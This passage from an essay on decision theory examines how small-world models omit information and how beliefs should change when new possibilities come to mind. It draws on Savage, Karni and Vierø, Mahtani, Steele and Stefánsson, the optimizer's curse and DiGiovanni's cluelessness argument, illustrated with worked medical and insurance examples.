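Jones can use the wrong probability and still choose correctly within the small world that produced it. If he multiplies 5/6 by the convertible's average value of 60, he gets 50, which is what the ticket is worth. He can go wrong if he combines figures from different small worlds. If he multiplies his true credence of 1/2 by 60, he will value the ticket at 30 and sell it for cash worth 40. The treatment table does not have this problem because each cell has its own average, whereas Jones uses one figure for the convertible whether or not he gets his holiday.

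Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead people in practice. They are clearly safe in an ordinary lottery, for example, because the numbers on the balls normally have nothing to do with how much the winner will enjoy a car. But he couldn't find a general way to check the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he considered this "ground for caution". Drechsler reports that Shafer was much harsher, calling the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and pointing out that nobody can verify whether their small-world probabilities agree with it.

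### Doing without the grand world

Shafer (1986) concludes in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis is merely an argument by analogy, comparing the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. People construct small worlds to make this comparison. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better.

On this view, the doctor who uses the treatment table is comparing her patient to a ticket drawn from a drum in which 30% of the tickets are marked "ill". If she knows of the allergy, the comparison is poor, because she already knows something important about this ticket. She should treat the omitted information as an objection to her argument and ask how serious it is. She may find that "this drug would harm this patient" is a better argument than any calculation. Shafer's view doesn't require her to imagine a grand world, but it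 has no formula for how good an analogy must be, so two doctors who disagree about whether a fact spoils the comparison will have to argue about it. Savage similarly left the choice of small worlds to judgement.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) compares Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with conditioning, to Euclid's geometry. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as Euclid's axioms imply, but the angles of a huge triangle drawn on the surface of the earth can add up to a lot more. Binmore likewise thinks that Bayesian theory is correct in small worlds and that people are wrong to apply it everywhere.

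His reason concerns where priors come from. He imagines Alice asking herself what she would believe after each course of events she might experience. Her first answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they fit together. A single prior can then summarise them all, and conditioning just saves her from having to remember each answer. But this works only if she has considered every piece of information that might arrive. If something she never considered turns up, she has no earlier answer to look up, and Binmore sees no reason why she must condition.

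By this standard, a doctor who has already thought about what an allergy would mean can start from the table and change her mind as planned if she finds an allergy in the file. If it had never occurred to her that patients might be allergic, she should rethink the problem. This is sensible advice, but it makes small worlds very rare. No doctor has worked out in advance what she would believe after everything a patient might tell her, so the treatment table wouldn't count as a small world. Savage's standard was easier to meet, since he expected people to confine their attention "artificially" to part of a larger problem. Under the averaging condition, the table can be right for the doctor's present choice even if she hasn't decided how she would react to every possible discovery.

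Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, give examples of two extremes. A soup manufacturer can use geometry to work out which shape of can holds 12 ounces with the least tin, and can safely say that no other design uses less. A manufacturer designing a flight control system can't be sure what conditions the aircraft will meet, so it is much less clear what "optimal" would mean. The doctor's case falls between these. She may have good statistics on the illness and the allergy, but she can't be sure that nothing else about the patient matters.

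### Values that survive refinement

Another response is to change the theory so that it doesn't matter how finely one divides up the possibilities. Richard Jeffrey did this in the 1960s, using mathematics developed by Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "I treat the patient" or "the patient is ill". Every proposition that the agent considers possible has both a probability and a value. The value of an act A is

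V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) V(A and S)

where the states S can be any set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The value of "A and S" is in turn an average over any further details:

V(A and S) = Σ_d P(d | A and S) V(A and S and d)

Substituting the second formula into the first gives the value of A calculated directly from the finer possibilities. This is the averaging condition again, but now it is part of the definition of value. The theory needs no final level of outcomes, because we can always divide a proposition further without changing its value.

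The drunk driver from the first section shows how this differs from Savage's approach. With the states "accident" and "no accident", Savage's formula uses the same probability of an accident for both acts, so drinking always comes out 1 unit better. We have to use different states to get the right answer.

| | Accident either way (0.01) | Accident only if he drinks (0.04) | No accident either way (0.95) |
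|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | −100 | −100 | 1 |
| Do not drink | −101 | 0 | 0 |

Savage's formula now gives −4.05 for drinking and −1.01 for not drinking. Jeffrey's formula gives these values with either set of states, because it uses the probability of an accident given each act. A person who follows Jeffrey therefore doesn't have to find the right set of states first.

Under this theory, the doctor still can't ignore the allergy. Her value for "I treat the patient and the patient is ill" must be an average weighted by her own credences, which is −20 if she is certain of the allergy. If she copies the 70 from the table, her values are inconsistent, and she may notice this only when she thinks about the allergy explicitly. The theory's guarantee that refining the problem won't change her values therefore holds only if those values already reflected everything she knew.

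The Jeffrey–Bolker theory has two other drawbacks. It is a form of evidential decision theory, so it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also doesn't fully solve Savage's difficulty with probabilities, because under it a person's preferences usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and values.

### Estimating what one would prefer

James Joyce, whose rule for describing outcomes came up in connection with the treatment table, wanted a causal theory that was equally indifferent to how one divides up the possibilities. According to Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, Joyce objected that Lewis's version of causal decision theory fails to apply to the small-world decisions that people really face. Joyce's own version replaces P(S | A) in Jeffrey's formula with the probability that S would hold if one were to do A. (Stern tries to rescue Lewis's version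 instead, by using causal models to interpret his hypotheses about what depends on what.)

Joyce holds that a choice in a small world is rational only if the decision maker can regard it as her best estimate of what she would prefer in the grand world. She must believe that solving the full problem would lead her to the same act, though she doesn't have to solve it.

This makes some omitted information relevant even if one doesn't know what it is. Suppose the doctor sees a red sticker on the patient's file and can't remember what it stands for, but does remember that most red stickers warn against a standard treatment. She can't fill in a larger table, but she now has reason to doubt that she would still prefer treating if she could fill it in. She should find out what the sticker means, or at least not rely on the smaller table. The patient's surname gives her no such reason for doubt, so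 she can ignore it.

Joyce asks for an estimate of what one would prefer in a problem that nobody could write down, so Shafer's complaint that the grand world is a fiction seems to apply. But people often estimate the result of a calculation they can't carry out. A chess player can judge that a position is winning without working through every continuation, and can have good evidence for this from earlier games. Joyce's standard is reasonable if we understand it as asking for this kind of estimate, although it doesn't include a method for making one.

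### What a homeowner has not considered

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when someone can safely solve a small problem without having considered the rest at all. They divide the full problem into a part she considers and a part she doesn't, each with its own uncertainties and its own choices. They then prove that the best choice in the part she considers belongs to a best overall plan if two conditions hold. One is that her utility has the form

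u = u₁ + u₂ + k u₁u₂

where u₁ is the utility of the part she considers, u₂ is the utility of the part she doesn't, and k is a constant for which 1 + ku₁ and 1 + ku₂ are always positive. The other is that the uncertainties in the two parts are independent.

The proof depends on rewriting the formula as 1 + ku = (1 + ku₁)(1 + ku₂). If the two parts are independent, the expected value of this product is the product of the expected values. The unconsidered part then multiplies the results of all her options by the same positive number, which can't change their ranking. If k is 0, the utilities add up, and she doesn't need independence.

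Grant and Quiggin give u(c) = 1 − exp(−αc) as one example of a utility function that fits, where c is an amount of money and α is a positive constant. Someone with this function is equally averse to a given risk however rich she is. They also mention a decision about flood insurance for a house in Houston, which we can use to show the effect of independence.

Suppose the homeowner has a 10% chance of losing $100,000 in a flood, and α is 1/100,000. The most she should pay for full insurance is the premium m for which exp(m/100,000) = 0.9 + 0.1e. This is about $15,900, so she turns down a policy that costs $20,000 without considering her job. If she also has an independent 10% chance of losing $100,000 in wages, her limit is still $15,900, and ignoring her job did no harm. But suppose she would lose her job exactly when there is a flood, because her workplace is in the same valley. Without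 insurance, a flood would then cost her $200,000. Her limit rises to about $33,500, and she should have bought the policy. If she were indifferent to risk, her limit would be $10,000 in all three cases.

The doctor's problem fails the condition on utility. Under that condition, nothing left out of the simplified problem can reverse the ranking of two outcomes in it. The allergy does reverse a ranking, because treating an ill patient is better than not treating them if they don't have the allergy, and worse if they do. The treatment table can still be right, because someone who knew how common the allergy was has averaged over it. Grant and Quiggin's conditions are for people who can't do this because they have no credences about what was left out.

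Grant and Quiggin argue that these conditions should particularly interest people who use formal methods. A rule of thumb can take into account a broad and vague range of considerations, whereas a formal analysis needs a probability for every possibility, so in practice it covers very few. The conditions describe the problem as a fully informed observer would see it, so the homeowner can't check whether floods are independent of something that has never occurred to her. But she can ask how a flood would affect her besides damaging the house, and that might well remind her of her job.

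## Possibilities the decision maker has not thought of

When the homeowner remembers her job, she starts to consider a possibility that was missing from her problem, though she learns nothing new about floods or her employer. Philosophers and economists call this change awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account without gathering evidence or thinking further. People can therefore be unaware of something familiar that has slipped their mind, as well as of something they have no concept of. For example, the people who chose Iceland's first hydroelectric plant over imported coal in 1904 arguably made the right choice, but they did not consider one of the best reasons for it, which was what burning coal would do to the climate.

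Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes being unaware of an event from being uncertain about it. An uncertain person can conceive of the event but doesn't know whether it has happened, while an unaware person has no conception of it. Unawareness also differs from a credence of zero. A doctor whose credence in an allergy is 0 has a credence of 1 that there is no allergy, and should be willing to bet on that at any odds. A doctor who has never thought of allergies has neither credence. Holliday's model captures this by making people aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its negation.

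Being unaware of a possibility can still make people overconfident about things they have thought of. Holliday's example is an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable. If someone told him about a sophisticated kind of fraud, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out.

### Why conditioning can't add a possibility

Suppose a doctor thinks her patient has either disease A or disease B, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. A test result can move credence from one disease to the other, but the total stays at 1.

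The patient actually has disease C, which she has never thought of. To condition on a result e, she would need

P(C | e) = P(C and e) / P(e)

but she has no figure for the numerator. If we fill it in with 0, on the grounds that she gives all her credence to A and B, the answer is 0 whatever e is. She could receive a hundred results that hardly ever occur with either A or B, and conditioning would still leave her certain that the patient has one of them. Someone who has never thought of McCarthy's bridge is in the same position.

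Conditioning can only rule possibilities out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, contrast this with discoveries that add possibilities. Columbus presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but he couldn't have considered finding a new continent.

### Keeping the old proportions

Karni and Vierø propose a rule for what to do after such a discovery. Credence should move to the new possibilities from the old ones in proportion, so that any two old possibilities keep their relative probabilities:

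P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here P is the doctor's credence before she hears of C, and P₊ is her credence afterwards. If she gives C a credence of 0.1, she has 0.9 left for diseases A and B. A gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and B gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so their ratio stays 3 to 2. If she later rules out C, conditioning returns her credences to 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule is the reverse of ordinary conditioning.

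The doctor's choice may change even though the ratio stays the same. Suppose one drug is worth 100 to a patient with A and 0 to a patient with B, and a second is worth 40 with A and 80 with B. Before she hears of C, the first drug's expected value is 60 and the second's is 56. If the first is worth −100 to a patient with C and the second is worth 0, their expected values become 44 and 50.4, and she should switch to the second.

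Steele and Stefánsson distinguish this kind of discovery, which they call expansion, from refinement, which divides a possibility one already had. If the doctor learns that A comes in two strains, reverse Bayesianism tells her to divide the 0.6 between them and leave B at 0.4. In neither case does the rule say how much credence the new possibility should get. The doctor has to find the 0.1 for C in some other way, for example by asking how common the disease is. (Whether she should keep commitments that she made while unaware of C is a further question.)

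The rule is appealing because merely thinking of C seems to give her no reason to favour A over B. Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms about preferences, for a set of complete and mutually exclusive states. Problems arise when other authors apply it to propositions in general.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that look the same when written down. In one, you are staying at a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower. You think it must be either the landlord or Bob, and give each a credence of 0.5. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

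Reverse Bayesianism requires "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" to keep equal credences, because their credences were equal before. Any credence you give to the singer being another tenant would make the second claim more probable than the first, so you have to give that possibility 0.

Restricting the rule to propositions that can't both be true would exclude that pair, but the other tenant would still get 0. "Landlord" and "a tenant" can't both be true, and they cover all the possibilities you have in mind, so each must stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" can't both be true either, so Bob must stay level with the landlord at 0.5, which is the whole probability of "a tenant".

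The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and raise the credence in "a tenant". If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each.

In Mahtani's other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Your credence is 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Treating this like the flat case would reduce your credence in heads to 0.4, which is absurd for a fair coin. Your credences in heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and your credence in a lion should fall by whatever you assign to Stonehenge.

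| Singer | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The "before" columns are identical and the new possibility fits into each case in the same way, but the right answers differ. So no rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations between the propositions can give the right answer in both cases.

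Mahtani thinks the missing factor is an attitude you already had to the possibility you weren't thinking about. Suppose the singer shouts something that shows he is another tenant. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you are an old friend of both men and know their small flat well. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either case, so something else in your mind must explain the difference. Mahtani suggests that you may even have had a credence all along that there was another tenant, in the sense that you were disposed to accept some bets on it and refuse others.

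This is plausible for a tenant or a coin. It is harder to believe that Columbus had a credence in America, and Mahtani leaves open the cases that involve radically new concepts. I think a simpler explanation for the coin is that you had different reasons for your two sets of credences, and someone who sees only the numbers doesn't know those reasons. You gave heads 0.5 because you knew the coin was fair, and a new engraving doesn't affect that. You gave the landlord 0.5 because he was one of two people who might be singing, and now there are three.

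### Discoveries that are evidence

Another reason Steele and Stefánsson reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule is that thinking of a new possibility can change how one should interpret existing evidence. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that your birthday is coming up and that they may be planning a surprise party.

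Suppose your credence was 0.8 that they were having an affair and 0.2 that they were just good friends. You now give the party a credence of 0.5. If there is a party, they are just good friends, and if there isn't, you think the odds are the same as before. Your new credence is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 that they are having an affair and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 that they are just good friends. The ratio of the first credence to the second has gone from 4:1 to 2:3, and nobody would call you irrational for changing it.

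One could instead adopt a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. Under this rule, your new credences, conditional on the possibilities you used to consider, should equal your old ones. The party example satisfies it, because given no party your credence in an affair is still 0.8. Mahtani's coin example violates it, because given that the coin shows either heads or a lion, your credence in a lion used to be 0.5, and on the figures in the table it is now 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

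Noticing a new distinction can also change how likely you should think something is, even if it only divides up possibilities you had already considered. Suppose you are going to a cinema that shows films in French or German, and you wonder whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the difficulty of the language will matter too, since you speak neither language well. The owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably simple, and you associate simple language with thrillers. You should now be more confident that the film is a thriller, even though you haven't thought of a new genre and nobody has told you anything.

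A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that in each of these changes, awareness first grows without altering the old ratios, and the decision maker then separately learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, since nothing happens that would count as the separate learning. They conclude that there is no general rule for keeping old credences fixed when awareness grows. The old ratio between two propositions should stay the same if the discovery doesn't favour either, but the decision maker has to judge in each case whether it does.

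Learning that one has overlooked something can be informative too. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, imagine someone who thinks he fully understands a situation, sees another person behaving strangely, and reasonably suspects that this person is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had never considered. Even if the fact doesn't explain the behaviour, he now knows that he didn't fully understand the situation, so he should think it more likely that the other person has good reasons. Halpern and Piermont use "shadow propositions" to represent whatever such a person vaguely suspects he is missing. When he discovers something, a definite proposition replaces one of the shadow propositions.

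*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) deals with discoveries that arrive together with evidence. A patient knows that he has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient could not have conditioned on this beforehand, because he had no credence in C2.

Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, his new credences must be ones he could have reached by extending his old ones to the new possibilities and then conditioning. If he divides his credence in C equally between C1 and C2, each gets 1/8. Removing C2 leaves 7/8, so his new credences are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The ratio of A to B hasn't changed, because the evidence didn't count against either.

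The rule doesn't tell him to divide C equally. If nearly all cases of C are C1, his credence in A should stay close to 1/2, and if nearly all are C2, it should rise to nearly 2/3, but it can't go outside that range. Some evidence, however, neither implies nor is implied by anything he had considered. Piermont shows that extended Bayesianism then places almost no restriction on his new credences, except that anything he gave a credence of 0 must stay at 0. Piermont compares learning such evidence to a paradigm shift.

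### Keeping a place for "something else"

The doctor could have avoided much of this trouble by including "something else" in her list of diseases from the start. Philosophers call this a catch-all. Suppose she begins with 0.54 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.1 for something else. When she hears of C, she can divide the 0.1 without changing her credences in A and B, perhaps giving 0.06 to C and leaving 0.04 for diseases she still hasn't thought of.

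A catch-all also lets her learn that her list is inadequate. Suppose she gets a test result that occurs in 2% of patients with A and 3% of patients with B. If she thinks it would occur in 20% of patients with something else, her credence in something else should rise from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.54 × 0.02 + 0.36 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.48

and she should consult a specialist. Without the catch-all, the same result would merely have moved some credence from A to B.

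Critics ask where the 0.1 and the 20% come from. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable, because the catch-all covers every hypothesis nobody has thought of yet. Others have concluded that Bayesians should do without this probability and use only credences relative to the possibilities someone has in mind.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox view, on which the full set of possibilities never changes and people learn by conditioning. On this view a person whose awareness grows is simply drawing finer distinctions within "something else". Her reply to Salmon is that one can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing what it covers. Suppose a friend gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry. If you know that your friend loves experimental literature,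 you have good reason to think the book is something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories turned out to be false similarly has evidence that the right theory is one that nobody has formulated.

She adds that familiar propositions can be just as hard to assess. If you have never talked to your friend about novels or poetry, you may have no idea which is more likely. Because this difficulty also affects ordinary propositions, it is not a special reason to ban the catch-all.

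Steele and Stefánsson object for a different reason. To understand a catch-all such as "every possibility I haven't thought of", a person would need some grasp of the whole set of possibilities, and it is hard to see how she could have it. Many people also don't suspect that they are missing anything, so a catch-all would misdescribe how they reason. For people who do suspect this, Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for the kinds of thing the person thinks she may have left out.

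The two sides recommend much the same table for a doctor who suspects that her list is incomplete. They disagree more about a doctor who doesn't suspect this. De Canson's approach can describe her as giving the catch-all "something else" no credence, but then conditioning can't help her when C turns up.

### How often to expect something new

Past surprises are one guide to how much credence to reserve. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines rules that statisticians developed for problems such as estimating whether the next animal a biologist catches will belong to a new species. In the most general of these rules, after T observations of which N were new when they appeared,

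P(the next is new) = (αN + θ) / (T + θ)

The number θ reflects how strongly one expected novelties at the start, and α reflects how much each novelty makes one expect more.

Suppose a doctor in a remote clinic has seen 100 patients with 12 different diseases. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability that the next patient has a disease she hasn't seen before is 7/101, or about 7%. If the 100 patients had only 3 diseases between them, the probability would be about 2.5%. A rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 sets α to 0 and θ to 1. It gives about 1% in both cases, because it depends only on how many patients she has seen.

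She can use these formulas without being able to name or imagine the next disease. They also agree with reverse Bayesianism, since a new disease leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. But they assume that observations are made in a similar way, so the order of known and new cases doesn't matter. This assumption fits patients at a clinic better than it fits inventions. The person using the formulas must also supply α and θ. Schipper shows how to infer both from someone's choices, but this reveals only what that person expects, which may be wrong.

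### What the unknown is worth

To choose between acts, a decision maker also needs some idea of how good or bad a surprise would be. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014; final version 2017), Karni and Vierø extend their earlier model to people who expect surprises. They add a consequence x, meaning "none of the above". In their example, each of two medicines may succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect that nobody has yet described. A state specifies what each medicine would do, so there are nine states.

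| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine: x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old medicine succeeds** | describable | describable | partly describable |
| **Old medicine fails** | describable | describable | partly describable |
| **Old medicine: x** | partly describable | partly describable | not describable |

Karni and Vierø want to measure the value of x, a consequence nobody has thought of, from what people choose, so they can use only bets whose prizes could be delivered. If each medicine either succeeds or fails, nobody could deliver x. Karni and Vierø therefore allow x as a prize only in the five states where something new turns up. This is enough to show that a person who satisfies their axioms acts as if she assigned x both a probability and a utility.

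Suppose success has utility 100, failure 0, and an unknown effect u. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.7 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.02, so its expected utility is 70 + 0.02u. The new one succeeds with probability 0.8 and has an unknown effect with probability 0.08, so its expected utility is 80 + 0.08u. The new medicine is better unless u is below about −167. A patient who puts u at −200 should therefore take the old one, which has an expected utility of 66, compared with 64 for the new one.

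In this model, u represents how a person feels about the unknown, such as fear or excitement. Steele and Stefánsson think u should depend mostly on evidence, like any other estimate. Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker may prefer this to doing nothing in every situation she can describe, and still reject it because of what she can't describe. Suppose the proposal is better by 10 in the situations she can describe, which have a total probability of 0.9, and worse by 200 in the rest. Its overall advantage is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. She may have chosen the −200 because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have often been harmful.

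A discovery can make people feel more ignorant or less. Karni and Vierø note that exploring new regions of the Earth left fewer to explore, whereas learning the structure of DNA showed biologists how much more there was to find out. In their model, the probability of x can therefore go up or down after a discovery. If the doctor hears of disease C and thinks there must be dozens like it, she may reasonably assign a probability above 0.1 to something else.

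An extra column helps less with an overlooked feature that affects every column. If all the policymaker's situations differ in some unknown way, she can't compare them with a situation she understands completely. She can only try to reflect that difference in the utilities of the situations she has listed.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Experts sometimes report extremely small probabilities of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, apply a good theory to a bad model, or contain a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability one needs is

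P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an expert calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Arguments of this kind fail one time in a thousand, and if this one fails, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. The true risk is a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

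Ord and colleagues use the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that figure in the calculation only lowers the estimated risk from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Adding a second safety argument that fails just as rarely, and independently of the first, reduces the risk far more, to about two in a billion, because both arguments would fail only one time in a million.

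"Not A" works much like a catch-all, because it covers every mistake in the argument without naming any. The formula follows from the probability axioms, so one can dispute only the figures. The chance that the argument fails is easier to estimate, since people can check how often similar published calculations have contained serious errors. The risk if it fails is harder to estimate. It should be whatever risk one would have assumed without the argument, since a flaw in an argument for safety does not prove that there is danger. If we change that figure from one in a thousand to one in a million, the total risk is again only about two in a billion.

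### Choosing the best estimate

Unnoticed errors do extra damage when someone compares several options and picks the one that looks best. Suppose two projects are each worth 10. An analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so her estimates are right on average. There are four equally likely combinations of estimates.

| First estimate | Second estimate | Higher estimate |
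|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

The higher estimate is 11 on average, but whichever project she chooses is worth 10. With ten projects, the highest estimate would be 12 unless all ten estimates were too low, which happens about one time in a thousand.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, in general, people who take their estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are each worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the simulated figures but not that pattern.

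Omitted information is one source of these errors. If nobody has thought of a project's main drawback, its estimated value will be too high, and it is more likely to rank first. An analyst should therefore be particularly suspicious of the winner, even though she doesn't know what is wrong with it. An omission that affects every option equally doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't change the ranking.

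Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how good such options usually are. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose projects of this kind are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One project has an estimate of 16 from a rough analysis, with a standard error of 4. Its weight is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so its adjusted value is 10 + 0.2 × (16 − 10) = 11.2. Another project has an estimate of 13 from a careful analysis, with a standard error of 1. Its weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so its adjusted value is 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4, which makes it the better choice. If both analyses had been equally accurate, the adjustment would have reduced both estimates but kept their order.

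Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charities in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He criticised donors who multiply together a few rough guesses, conclude that some charity does a thousand times as much good as the alternatives, and give it their money. He argued that they should shrink such estimates towards a prior, and by more when the evidence is weaker.

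Adjusting estimates toward a prior can leave a very high estimate lower than a modest one. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has a standard error equal to the estimate, then an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 100 to about 0.01.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 10 is practically impossible. If a few charities are ten times as good as one would normally expect, the donor's prior should allow for them, and an estimate of 10 deserves more weight. Karnofsky's general advice doesn't depend on the normal distribution, but the amount of shrinking does.

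### Whether these allowances have any basis

A sceptic may say that all of these allowances are made up. The person making them doesn't know what she has overlooked, so she can't know how likely it is or how much it matters.

Decision makers can often estimate how likely a surprise is without knowing what it will be. A doctor choosing between an old drug and a new one can look up how often drugs turned out, ten years after approval, to have serious side effects that the trials had missed. An analyst can compare her past estimates with what happened. Both have to decide which past cases are similar enough to count, as does anyone who uses statistics.

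The doctor also only needs to know how the surprises differ between her options. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, someone choosing a pension can ignore the possibility that a meteorite wipes out humanity, because that would ruin every pension equally. Similarly, if two drugs are chemically almost identical, an unknown side effect of one is probably a side effect of the other.

The sceptic has a better case where there is no comparable record and the unforeseen effects could be enormous. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) makes this case about people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, including people in the distant future. These altruists have to compare the total consequences of their acts, but they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. DiGiovanni argues that their estimates should therefore be ranges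 instead of single figures, and that the ranges are too wide to show which act is better.

Suppose a decision maker gives a total credence of 0.8 to the futures she can describe, and policy A is better than policy B by 10 in those futures. They contribute 0.8 × 10 = 8 to A's overall advantage. In the other futures, which have a total credence of 0.2, she can say only that the difference is somewhere between 100 in A's favour and 100 in B's. These contribute between −20 and 20, so A's overall advantage is between −12 and 28, and she can't say which policy is better. If she could reduce the limit from 100 to 30 in each direction, A's overall advantage would be between 2 and 14, and she should choose A.

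DiGiovanni denies that we can assume unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so that they cancel out and leave A ahead by 8. People have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a policy was good or bad, and not knowing which way the next one will point isn't evidence that both directions are equally likely. I think this is right, but it doesn't establish how wide a range of unforeseen differences we should allow for. The person in the example can compare the policies only if the unforeseen difference is at most 40 in either direction, so DiGiovanni needs to show that the range is wide enough to prevent comparison in nearly every choice an altruist faces.

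In June 2026 Tremlett and Aldred announced an essay competition for responses to the argument, with up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. One of the published entries, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026), concerns DiGiovanni's standard for preferring one act to another. To meet it, one must in some sense expect that an idealised agent, who could add up all the consequences, would give the preferred act the higher expected value. This is close to Joyce's requirement for choices in small worlds. The essay points out that the standard allows people to reach the idealised agent's verdict without adding up the consequences themselves. A donor could do this if she had good evidence that acts of a certain kind usually turn out well, but nobody has a record of how acts turn out over thousands of years.

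Even if DiGiovanni is right, people still have reasons to choose one act over another. According to *Cluelessness* (2026), which summarizes DiGiovanni's argument, the argument applies only to impartial concern for all the consequences and doesn't imply that nothing we do matters. The doctor has a duty to her patient and far fewer consequences to consider, so she can still have good grounds for preferring the old drug to the new one.

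## When experts overrule a formula because of facts it omits

Researchers have spent nearly a century comparing formulas with experts who know things the formulas leave out. A formula here is any fixed rule that predicts an outcome from recorded facts about a case, such as an equation for students' grades. An expert who has both a formula and further information must decide whether to overrule the formula. Researchers can check whether overruling was a good idea when there are many similar cases with recorded outcomes.

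### The broken leg

The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction started the modern debate. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go tonight. Then we learn that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would go on using the 0.90. (That was Meehl's figure in 1957. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the story with 0.84.)

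Clinicians like to cite this case when they depart from a formula. In 1957 Meehl gave four reasons why most of these departures are unlike it.

- A broken leg is an objective fact, which anyone can check with almost no risk of error.
- Its connection with staying at home is nearly perfect, as everybody knows from experience.
- The connection doesn't depend on the other facts in the equation, since a hip cast immobilises old and young professors alike.
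- Nobody needs a disputed theory to get from the leg to the prediction.

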